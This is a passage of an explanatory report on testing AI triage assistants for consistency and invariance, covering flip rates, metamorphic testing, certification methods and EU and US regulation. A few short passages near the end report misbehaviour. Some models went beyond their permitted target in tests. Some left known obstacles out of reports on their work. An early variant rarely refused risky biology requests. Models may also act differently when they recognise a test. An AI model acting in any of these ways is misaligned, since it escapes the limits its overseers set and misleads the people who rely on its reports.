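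MedGemma appears steady, but its accuracy was already low and had little room to fall. Giving every patient the most common answer to each question would have been right about 84% to 86% of the time, more often than either MedGemma or DeepSeek was on the original cases.

### What the physicians' agreement can show

A change of tone can also change the medical evidence, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. This excluded 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit and the question.

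On cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, GPT-4o's average loss under colourful tone was about 5 points, compared with about 10 originally. Roughly half of the original loss therefore came from cases where the majority had changed too. The remaining loss is better evidence of a fault, because most physicians saw no reason to change their recommendation.

The physicians' change of 0.8 points is less informative. The researchers had selected cases in which the physicians' majority was stable, which almost guaranteed a small change. A model would also look steadier on cases selected because its answers hadn't changed. The restricted analysis shows that the models react when physicians don't, but not how much steadier physicians are in general.

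It also does not prove that the two versions were medically equivalent. When new mistakes and new right answers cancel out, the change in accuracy understates the flip rate, so the models probably changed more answers than the table suggests.

The largest losses in the study are the hardest to explain. On whether a patient needed to be seen, DeepSeek lost between 21 and 24 points after each of the four edits, even on the restricted cases. It would be surprising if swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding "really" and adding "maybe" all had the same effect. The cause may be something the edited texts share, such as having been rewritten by GPT-4o. The study didn't test this with a neutral control, in which GPT-4o would have rewritten the message without changing its tone or the patient's gender.

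GPT-4o's results suggest that tone had some effect beyond that of rewriting. On the Reddit posts, the model lost 5 points when gender was swapped, 7 when it was removed, 8 when the tone was uncertain and 10 when it was colourful. But the differences between the edits are smaller than the loss common to all of them.

In two of the published cases, a few hedging words changed the models' advice in opposite directions. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch. When the message was reworded to sound less certain, all five models started recommending a test or other resource, although the physicians still saw no need for one. The other patient had cancer and had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week. In the edited message, the patient reported "some" difficulty and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending a visit or a test,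 although the physicians still wanted both.

The second mistake is more dangerous, since patients could miss care they need because they sound polite or hesitant. Across the study, however, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and edits often made this worse. A clinic using such a model might provide more visits and tests overall and still miss some patients who needed them.

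MedGemma's lower accuracy for female patients probably comes mostly from differences between the cases, not from the patients' stated gender. Gourabathina and colleagues report that the model was 8.5 points less accurate for female patients than for male ones when judging whether they needed to be seen. After the stated genders were swapped, it was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases that had originally involved women. If stated gender had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it. For the other models, most such differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

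These results don't contradict the finding that emotional stories barely affect models' decisions in lending and triage cases with explicit rules, because deciding whether a patient needs to be seen leaves more room for judgement than applying such rules.

### Earlier and weaker clinical evidence

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tested similar edits on 800 clinical texts and reached a similar conclusion, that models react more to gender and style than people do. Its human readers were 36 medical students, who often disagreed with one another. Its style edits were also less subtle and included words such as "wow" and "woah".

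The study's measure of stability makes its conclusion doubtful. The researchers used *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the decision on the original text helps to predict the decision on the edited one, and they took a high value as a sign of stability. But a model that recommends tests for every patient, before and after the edit, has a mutual information of zero, the lowest possible score, even though none of its answers changed. The models in the study came close to this. They recommended tests or referrals for nearly everyone and home care for almost no one, so their low scores may reflect near-constant answers more than sensitivity to style.

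In the same study, when GPT-4 turned a case into a dialogue or a summary, the students changed their decisions more than the models did, recommending more home care and fewer tests. The summaries may have left out or played down important symptoms, in which case the students were responding to a real loss of information. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' messages could therefore change its doctors' decisions even if the doctors never ask an AI system for advice.

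Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reports that models performed fairly well when synonyms replaced medical terms but often failed when sentences were reordered. In one example, reordering the description of a long-term smoker with a cough changed the diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs. The models included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and several much older designs, so the study is weak evidence about the models a patient would use today.

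The same caution applies to the other clinical studies. *The MedPerturb Dataset* used GPT-4 and Llama 3, and the five models in the larger triage study date from 2024 and 2025. They include GPT-4o but no current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's main Gemini line. The results are good evidence that accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee stability, but their percentages shouldn't be applied to current products.

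### Newer models

Later models still react to how someone presents a problem. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) compared results on formal and scientific versions of a reasoning task. The scientific framing had larger effects on three Claude models, including Claude Opus 5, than on three GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't show that Claude models are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 found the intended answer in 100% and 92% of the formal cases, compared with 73% each for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.5, so the Claude scores had more room to drop.

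*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest results on models from the second half of 2026. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models, 16 of them released after the researchers had finished collecting questions in late July. The questions are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

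The strict score for a family is the chance that four runs on each of its four questions, 16 in all, are right. If a model answers a question correctly in $c$ of six runs, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

The family's score is the product of this figure across its four questions. One mistake in a question's six runs reduces its figure to one third, so a family with a single mistake in 24 runs also scores one third.

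The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but their average strict score was 85.8%. The weakest of 12 models in one comparison scored 18.6%, although it almost always got at least one answer in a family right. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and found only 3% of them potentially correct, so scoring by meaning didn't cause this gap.

The best models have a strict score of about 86%. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The higher score means that the errors cluster in certain families. These models are more like Tool A, which keeps failing on the same cases, than like Tool B, which fails at random. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text.

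The strict score doesn't measure invariance, because it also penalises differences between runs. The variants can also have different correct answers, so a model that fails one may lack the skill rather than be reacting to an irrelevant detail. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer errors.

Four people answered each original question, and 91% of their individual answers were correct, a lower rate than the best models achieved across all the questions. But each person answered an original only once and didn't see the variants, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

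## Testing and certifying the two properties before deployment

A hospital that wants to buy a triage assistant can learn little about it from published results for other models, so someone has to test that product. Suppose the assistant reads a patient's message and recommends one of four levels of urgency: self-care, a routine appointment, a same-day appointment or an ambulance.

### Writing the contract and listing the changes

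The hospital first writes the contract, which might require the assistant to recommend the level of care a panel of physicians would choose when an adult writes in English about chest pain in a new conversation. It might also require that the level stay the same when a patient resends the message or changes its spelling, and rise when the symptoms become more dangerous. The contract should also specify the assistant's version and settings.

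Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, distinguish two kinds of check. *Validation* asks whether a system solves the right problem for its users, and *verification* asks whether its developers built it to the specification. Measuring a flip rate is verification. If the specification lists the wrong details as irrelevant, the assistant can pass every test and still harm patients, so physicians should review the list before testing starts. Part of it might look like this:

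| Change to the message | Expected effect on urgency |
|---|---|
| Misspellings, extra spaces, missing punctuation | None |
| A different patient name | None |
| "Sorry to bother you" at the start | None |
| Tightness "at rest" instead of "on stairs" | Higher |
| Tightness that no longer passes | Higher |
| A more anxious tone, or a different sex | Undecided until physicians have looked at the case |

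Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° still knows that it equals the sine of 143°. If a program gives clearly different values for the two, it has a fault.

In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues developed a similar method called CheckList for language software. It combines simple cases that any competent system should get right, edits that should leave the output unchanged, and edits that should change it in a known direction. In their user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs. Another team used it to find new bugs in their commercial product, which they had already tested extensively.

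### Making the edits and checking them

A simple program can add misspellings, and a language model can rewrite a message in a different tone. Physicians then have to confirm that the edited message still describes the same case. Physicians who see both versions side by side can say directly whether their advice would differ, but they may guess what the test is for. Having different physicians rate each version prevents this, but physicians sometimes disagree even about identical messages, so some harmless edits will appear to change the advice. The hospital could use the side-by-side check for most pairs and send the doubtful ones to separate raters.

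If 2% of the supposedly harmless edits change the right advice, even a perfect assistant will have a flip rate of 2%. A hospital that wants to show a flip rate below 1% therefore needs a set in which fewer than 1% of edits do this. It should also report how many pairs it threw out, because dropping every pair on which a physician hesitated would leave only the easy cases.

### Subtracting the background noise

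An assistant that sometimes changes its answer to an identical message will also sometimes change it after an edit, even if the edit had no effect. To measure this random variation, the tester runs the original and edited messages twice each.

Suppose the hospital makes one misspelt copy of each of 300 messages. The recommended level differs between the original and the copy in 24 cases, a flip rate of 8%. Two runs of the original differ in 15 cases (5%), and two runs of the misspelt copy differ in 21 (7%). The noise between runs therefore averages 6%, so the misspellings account for only about 2 of the 8 percentage points.

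The tester needs the noise from both versions. To see why, take an assistant that chooses between "urgent" and "not urgent", and let $p$ be the chance that it calls the original urgent and $q$ the chance that it calls the edited version urgent. The flip rate is $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$, and the two rerun rates are $2p(1-p)$ and $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of the rerun rates from the flip rate leaves

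$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\left[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\right]=(p-q)^2$$

An edit's effect can be measured by taking how often the original and edited versions get different answers (the flip rate) and subtracting the noise, which is how often two runs of the same version differ, averaged over both versions. The result is zero when the edit makes no difference and positive when it does. Subtracting only the original's noise can give a negative result even when the edit has an effect. If a misspelling raises the chance of "urgent" from 60% to 100%, the flip rate is 40%, but two runs of the original differ 48% of the time, so the result is −8 points. Two runs of the edited version never differ, so the average noise is 24% and the correct result is 16 points.

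Because the corrected figure squares the difference between the two chances, it makes moderate effects look small. An edit that lowers the chance of "urgent" from 90% to 70% adds only 4 points. To measure how far an edit shifts the advice, a tester should run both versions many times and compare the two chances directly.

The hospital should report the 8% as well as the 2%. Patients face the full 8%, and a random change of advice can hurt them as much as one caused by a typo. The 2% is useful to the developer because it suggests that taking a majority vote over several runs would help more than training the assistant on misspellings. But with only 300 cases, the margin of error on the 2% is roughly plus or minus three to four percentage points, so this test doesn't establish that misspellings have any effect.

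Makers of measuring instruments also separate these sources of variation. *Repeatability* is agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and *reproducibility* is agreement when the conditions change. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) apply both terms to medical AI. They point out that no instrument goes into clinical use without calibration and argue that AI systems should meet an equivalent standard. Their framework is a proposal, and a clinic that adopted it would still have to choose its own limits.

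### How many cases are enough

If an assistant flips on a share $f$ of all cases, the chance that $n$ independent cases show no flips is $(1-f)^n$. For $f = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is about 5%, so 300 independent cases without a flip give 95% confidence that the assistant flips on at most about 1% of all cases. When a test finds no flips, dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate 95% upper limit.

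| Independent cases | Flips found | Upper limit on the flip rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A rule that allows no flips in 300 cases will reject many good assistants. An assistant with a true flip rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would fail this test 78% of the time. If the hospital allows up to three flips, it needs about 775 cases to support the same limit, but this assistant's chance of passing rises from 22% to about 46%.

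Ten edits of one case do not count as ten independent cases. Suppose the hospital reaches 300 pairs by making ten edits to each of 30 messages. If a case lies on the border between two levels of urgency, most of its ten edits may flip, while the edits of a clear case all leave the answer alone. At worst, the 300 pairs carry no more information than 30 cases, and a test without flips supports a limit of 9.5% instead of 1%. The usual correction for $m$ edits of each of $c$ cases is

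$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{cm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two edits of the same case. At $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 pairs are worth about 55 cases. But if nothing flipped, the data can't reveal $\rho$, so the safest report is that none of 30 cases flipped under any of ten edits.

Testing each case with more edits is still worthwhile, because ten edits make a harder test than one. But the limits in the table apply to real use only if the hospital drew its cases at random from patients' messages and its edits resemble the variations patients produce.

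### The worst-affected group

The overall flip rate can be low even when the rate for one group is high. If 10% of patients write in a second language and have a flip rate of 12%, while everyone else has a rate of 1%, the overall rate is only 2.1%. The hospital should calculate the flip rate for each group, and it needs about 300 cases per group to support a 1% limit.

One group can have a much higher flip rate than the others by chance. Suppose the hospital splits 1,000 cases into 20 groups of 50, and the true flip rate is 2% in every group. There is about an 80% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 6% or more. The hospital should test the group with the worst result again on new cases before it concludes that the assistant treats those patients differently.

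It should also count flips in each direction separately, because a flip from "ambulance" to "routine appointment" is far more dangerous than the reverse.

### Setting a threshold by the harm

Zabolotnii and colleagues argue that medical errors don't all matter equally and that checking should concentrate on the dangerous ones. Thresholds can follow the same principle. For example, the hospital might receive 100,000 messages a year, 5,000 of them about emergencies, and every message might contain an irrelevant detail that could cause a flip.

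| Effect of the flip | Messages at risk each year | Flips the hospital would accept | Highest acceptable flip rate | Cases needed if none flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-emergency gets a level that is too high | 95,000 | 950 | 1% | 300 |
| An emergency gets a level that is too low | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| The same, with a stricter limit | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% | 15,000 |

The third column is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which testing cannot determine. One reasonable guide is how often the hospital's nurses change their advice when they read the same pairs of messages. The hospital should set the numbers before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever rate the assistant achieves.

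Sampling becomes impractical in the last row. To support a limit of one missed emergency a year, the hospital would need three years' worth of emergencies with no flips.

If the evidence falls short, the hospital can give the assistant a smaller job. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe three stages in which a system first only flags possible problems, then makes recommendations that staff review, and finally acts directly within narrow limits. An assistant with 300 clean cases might flag messages for a nurse, who would still decide whether to send an ambulance.

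### Removing the detail before the model sees it

Some methods guarantee invariance without relying on a sample of edits. The simplest is *input standardisation*, in which software removes an irrelevant detail, or converts it to a standard form, before the model reads the message. If the software replaces every patient's name with "the patient", two messages that differ only in the name become identical. The model can't respond to a difference it never receives, so the guarantee holds for a model of any size. (If the model is inconsistent, its answers may still vary between runs, but the name has no influence on them.)

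The guarantee covers only the detail that the software removes. Other parts of the input, called *proxies*, often reveal the same information. Adel and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether people released from prison will reoffend. Even when race is deleted from the records, the models can infer it with high precision, mainly from a person's neighbourhood and address. A triage assistant could likewise infer a patient's sex from "my prostate" or "since the menopause", but deleting these phrases would remove medical facts that the assistant needs.

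Standardisation can also introduce mistakes. A spelling corrector might change "hypretension" to "hypotension" (low blood pressure) when the user meant "hypertension" (high blood pressure). The assistant would then give sound advice about the wrong condition.

A stronger design turns the message into a form with fixed fields, such as the patient's age, whether the pain comes on at rest and whether it passes. A separate program then chooses the level of urgency from the form alone, so any two messages that produce the same form get the same level, whatever their spelling or tone. Zabolotnii and colleagues recommend something similar, a core of fixed clinical rules with a language model around it to check the context. The weak point is filling in the form, because a language model usually has to do it and a typo can still cause it to fill in a field incorrectly.

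The program that reads the form, however, may be small enough to check completely. A form with 12 yes/no fields can be filled in only 4,096 ways, so software can try them all in seconds and confirm that changing "pain at rest" from no to yes never lowers the urgency. This proves both consistency and sensitivity to a relevant change. The hospital then needs to sample cases only to test the step that fills in the form.

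### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* protects a model's answer against small changes of any kind. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version for images in 2019. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. If that answer has a probability $p$ above one half on a noisy copy, no change to the image smaller than

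$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is about 0.64. The system has to estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty, but it covers every change within the radius, including ones that no tester has thought of.

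On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 49% of the test images correctly with a certificate that no change smaller than 0.5 would alter the label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a typical image, a change of 0.5 is about a third of one brightness step out of 255. A hospital marker that turns 100 black pixels white in a greyscale scan is a change of size 10, so the certificate covers faint noise but falls far short of covering the marker.

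Text needs a different kind of noise, since nobody can add 0.3 to a word. A method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020 for images, and that other researchers adapted to text, hides most of the input at random. Suppose a message has $d$ words and the model reads only $k$ of them, chosen at random, in each of many runs. If someone replaces $r$ words, the chance that a run includes at least one of the new words is

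$$\Delta=1-\binom{d-r}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}$$

In all other runs, the model's input is unchanged. Even if every affected run switches to another answer, the original answer keeps its majority as long as its share of the votes was above $50\%+\Delta$.

The angina message, "I have angina. My chest goes tight on stairs...", has 23 words. If the model is given three of them in each run, $\Delta$ is 13% for one replaced word and 45% for four. The answer can then be certified against four misspelt words only if the model gives it in more than 95% of runs.

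An assistant with this certificate would be worse than one without it. The certificate covers every replacement of up to four words, and changing "on stairs" to "at rest" replaces only two. The assistant would therefore provably give the same advice to a patient whose angina comes on at rest as to one whose angina comes on when climbing stairs. A useful certificate for text has to be limited to a list of permitted replacements, such as common misspellings and true synonyms, and its value depends on the quality of that list. Some researchers have built smoothing methods that work this way for synonyms.

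Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so in principle it works for the largest commercial language models. The main obstacle is the number of queries. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image, and a language model that had to answer each patient's question thousands of times would be slow and expensive. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed system, so a hospital that tests the smoothed version and then deploys the ordinary one has no guarantee.

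### Formal verification

*Formal verification* treats a network as a set of equations and proves that no input in a given range can change its output. One common technique calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. Suppose a unit computes $2a-b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.2. The result must lie between 0.6 and 1.1. If the network answers "urgent" whenever the result is above 0.5, this proves, without testing individual inputs, that it will answer "urgent" for every input in the range.

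Such bounds get looser as they pass through a network. If $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then $a-a$ is always zero, but a method that tracks only ranges gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the calculated range may be too wide to prove that a network is invariant, even when it is. Exact methods avoid this but take much longer. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly.

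Later tools can handle some image networks with millions of parameters. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues trained small text models that were provably robust to every combination of word replacements from a fixed list. On film reviews, about 75% of the model's answers stayed correct whichever replacements an attacker chose.

Formal proof is much harder for a commercial language model. The model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, which the developer usually keeps secret, and it writes its answer over many steps, so a proof about a single step isn't enough. A proof that the model is insensitive to paraphrase would also need a precise definition of "every message with the same medical meaning", and nobody has one. A hospital in 2026 therefore shouldn't expect a formal proof for a whole assistant built on such a model, but it can reasonably ask for one that covers a small component,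 such as a program that chooses the level of urgency from a form.

An international standard already explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust, according to *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, Genorma's catalogue entry for the planned European version. The standard covers only method, so users still have to decide which changes to the input the proof should cover.

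### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" and systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. The hospital's assistant would probably count as high-risk if its purpose is to triage emergency patients. It is less clear whether a general chatbot would count because patients happen to ask it about chest pain.

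The European Commission's *Article 15* requires systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". On a natural reading, this means that accuracy and robustness must not decline over time. It doesn't clearly require a system to give the same answer to the same message. A tool that is right nine times in ten and fails at random could have the same accuracy every month while giving individual patients contradictory advice.

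Another paragraph of the Act comes closer to invariance by requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise when people interact with it. A patient's typo fits this description well. A patient's name or polite tone is not an error, so protection against those details affecting the output has to come mainly from other rules, such as the Act's provisions on biased data and general discrimination law.

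Article 15 sets no numerical levels. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, which explains the article's purpose, the appropriate level depends on what the system is for and on the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the standard may rise as models improve. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance, but the Act doesn't specify what those thresholds should be. Under Articles 13 and 15, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and robustness, which gives a hospital a right to ask for the results.

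*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards should eventually make them more precise, but most are unfinished. *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a July status sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the European standard on quality management as published and those on risk management, bias and cybersecurity as still in development. None of the major European projects on the sheet has "robustness" in its title. Work on a standard for accuracy began only on 4 August 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's project page for its *AI trustworthiness framework*.

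Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because of this delay. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as triage and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

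Under the amendment, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private clinic that buys an assistant in 2026 therefore can't assume that the law will later force the developer to meet Article 15, so it should write its own requirements into the purchase contract.

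### What US regulators ask

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In January 2025, the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends managing risks, data and the user interface throughout a product's life, from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). An FDA agenda places the final version on the "B-list" of documents the agency will publish if it has the resources.

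Updates to an AI system can invalidate any earlier test result. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can describe future changes to an AI device in advance, together with the tests that each change must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The developer of a triage assistant could include its paired tests and flip-rate limits in such a plan, so that a new version would reach patients only if it passed them. This would help keep patients' trust warranted after an update. But the guidance only makes recommendations, and the agency judges each device on evidence for its own intended use, so there is no general pass mark for consistency or invariance.

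US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, recommends testing models before use, including on data from outside the development sample and from later periods. It also recommends that experts independent enough to be objective challenge the model, and that the bank keep monitoring it. The guidance refers to a bank's own "established performance thresholds" but doesn't suggest any. Non-compliance with the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although unsafe practices or violations of law still can. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

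One of the recommended checks, *outcomes analysis*, compares a model's predictions with what happened later. In lending this check is incomplete, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A paired test can reveal a fault without any repayment data. For example, the bank has found a fault if changing only an applicant's name turns an approval into a refusal.

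The April guidance excludes generative AI (including language models) and AI agents. The OCC (2026) published a separate framework for these systems in November, for use by bank examiners. The framework, which calls AI "Super Intelligence" following a presidential order, suggests that banks could apply stricter controls where a failure could have worse consequences. By this measure, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

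The November framework also comes closer than the April guidance to addressing the problem of changing answers. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adapt its validation to a system's "non-determinism" and set its thresholds based on how much variation it expects and how serious the consequences could be. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable standards or requirements.

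None of these European or American rules sets a numerical threshold for consistency or invariance. Two assistants could therefore satisfy the same regulator with very different flip rates. A hospital or lender told that a product "meets the requirements" should ask what its flip rate is, how many independent cases that rate was measured on, what the result was for the worst-affected group, and who chose the threshold.

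## Whether behaviour seen in tests carries over to use

A flip rate describes one version of an assistant on one set of messages. Even if the hospital measured it well, it can poorly predict how the assistant will behave with next year's patients, who may bring different cases or leave out facts that the test writers always included. The developer may also change the product, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

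### When the patients change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and those it handles in use. It can raise the flip rate even if the assistant stays the same. Suppose the assistant flips on 1% of clear-cut messages and 12% of those on the border between two levels of urgency. If the share of borderline messages rises from 5% in summer to 25% in winter, when more patients are short of breath, the overall flip rate rises from about 1.6% to about 3.8%.

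A shift can also change how far an answer can be trusted, even if the assistant treats each message the same way. Suppose the assistant recommends an ambulance for 90% of emergencies and, wrongly, for 5% of other messages. At a hospital where 5,000 of 100,000 messages are emergencies, it recommends 4,500 ambulances correctly and 4,750 wrongly, so nearly half of its recommendations are right. At a clinic with 1,000 emergencies in 100,000 messages, it recommends 900 correctly and 4,950 wrongly, so only about 15% are right and the staff have much less reason to act on them.

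If a hospital has separate test results for each kind of case, it can recalculate the overall results when the mix of cases changes, but it can't account for a kind of case that nobody tested, such as a new virus. The right answer can also change. If physicians revise their advice about a symptom, a perfectly consistent assistant will keep giving everyone the old advice.

### When the developer changes the product

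A developer can update a model without changing its name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*), and on 7 October it published a safety report on an update to both (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). A clinic that tested "GPT-6 Sol" in September could therefore have been using a different version by mid-October. The report covers health tests, but the clinic can't tell from a developer's average scores whether its own patients still get the same advice.

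Behaviour can change a lot between versions. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

An update can also make some behaviour worse. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November with a safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the report's main findings. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they act as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. In a hospital, an assistant with this fault might recommend a treatment without mentioning that it had failed to open the patient's blood results.

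Safeguards can change a product's behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes outside testers giving several variants of the model a set of risky biology requests. With one layer of protection switched off, an early variant rarely refused. After the testers reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with full protection had refused throughout. A contract therefore has to name the safeguards and standing instructions as well as the model.

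### What happened when the public used chatbots

Test writers usually put all the relevant facts into one message, while real patients have to work out what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Each participant played the patient in one or two of ten scenarios written by three doctors. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

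The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

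Information got lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users hadn't told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added more later.

Participants then had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. A model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. (Part of the fall from about 70% to under 34.5% comes simply from the shorter lists, which have fewer chances of including a relevant condition.)

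Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. A single pair of messages can't show whether the wording or random sampling caused the difference, but either cause would be dangerous.

Common ways of testing medical chatbots did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions that matched a scenario while its users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results were also much more uniform; in 26 of 30 combinations of model and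 scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

The study's participants were acting, so they didn't feel the fear or pain of a real emergency, and its models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher test scores will help real users. The result for conditions is the clearest example of a test result that didn't carry over to use. A hospital would probably have rejected all three models for judging the level of care anyway, since even when tested alone they were right little more than half the time.

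A test of misspellings would not show how an assistant handles messages that leave out important details. Suppose a patient writes, "I have angina. My chest goes tight and it passes in a few minutes. Do I need to be seen today?" The message is spelt correctly but doesn't say whether the tightness comes on with exertion or at rest. The right advice depends on that, so the assistant should ask. A hospital can add incomplete messages to its tests and count the right follow-up question as the correct outcome. A test that doesn't allow follow-up questions, such as the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health, can't measure whether the assistant would ask for the missing details.

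### When a model recognises a test

Medical advice should be the same whether a message comes from a patient or a tester. A physician who discovers that a patient is an actor from a training course should still say that the symptoms call for an ambulance. By the professional standard, whether a message is a test is therefore an irrelevant detail, like a typo.

One objection is that some actions are fine in an exercise and wrong outside it. A security expert, for example, may break into a practice computer but not a stranger's. The difference, however, is that the practice computer's owner has given permission, and a model's instructions can state what it has permission to do. A model shouldn't treat its own suspicion that it is in an exercise as permission. If the suspicion is wrong, acting on it may harm someone, which is worse than failing an exercise by treating it as real.

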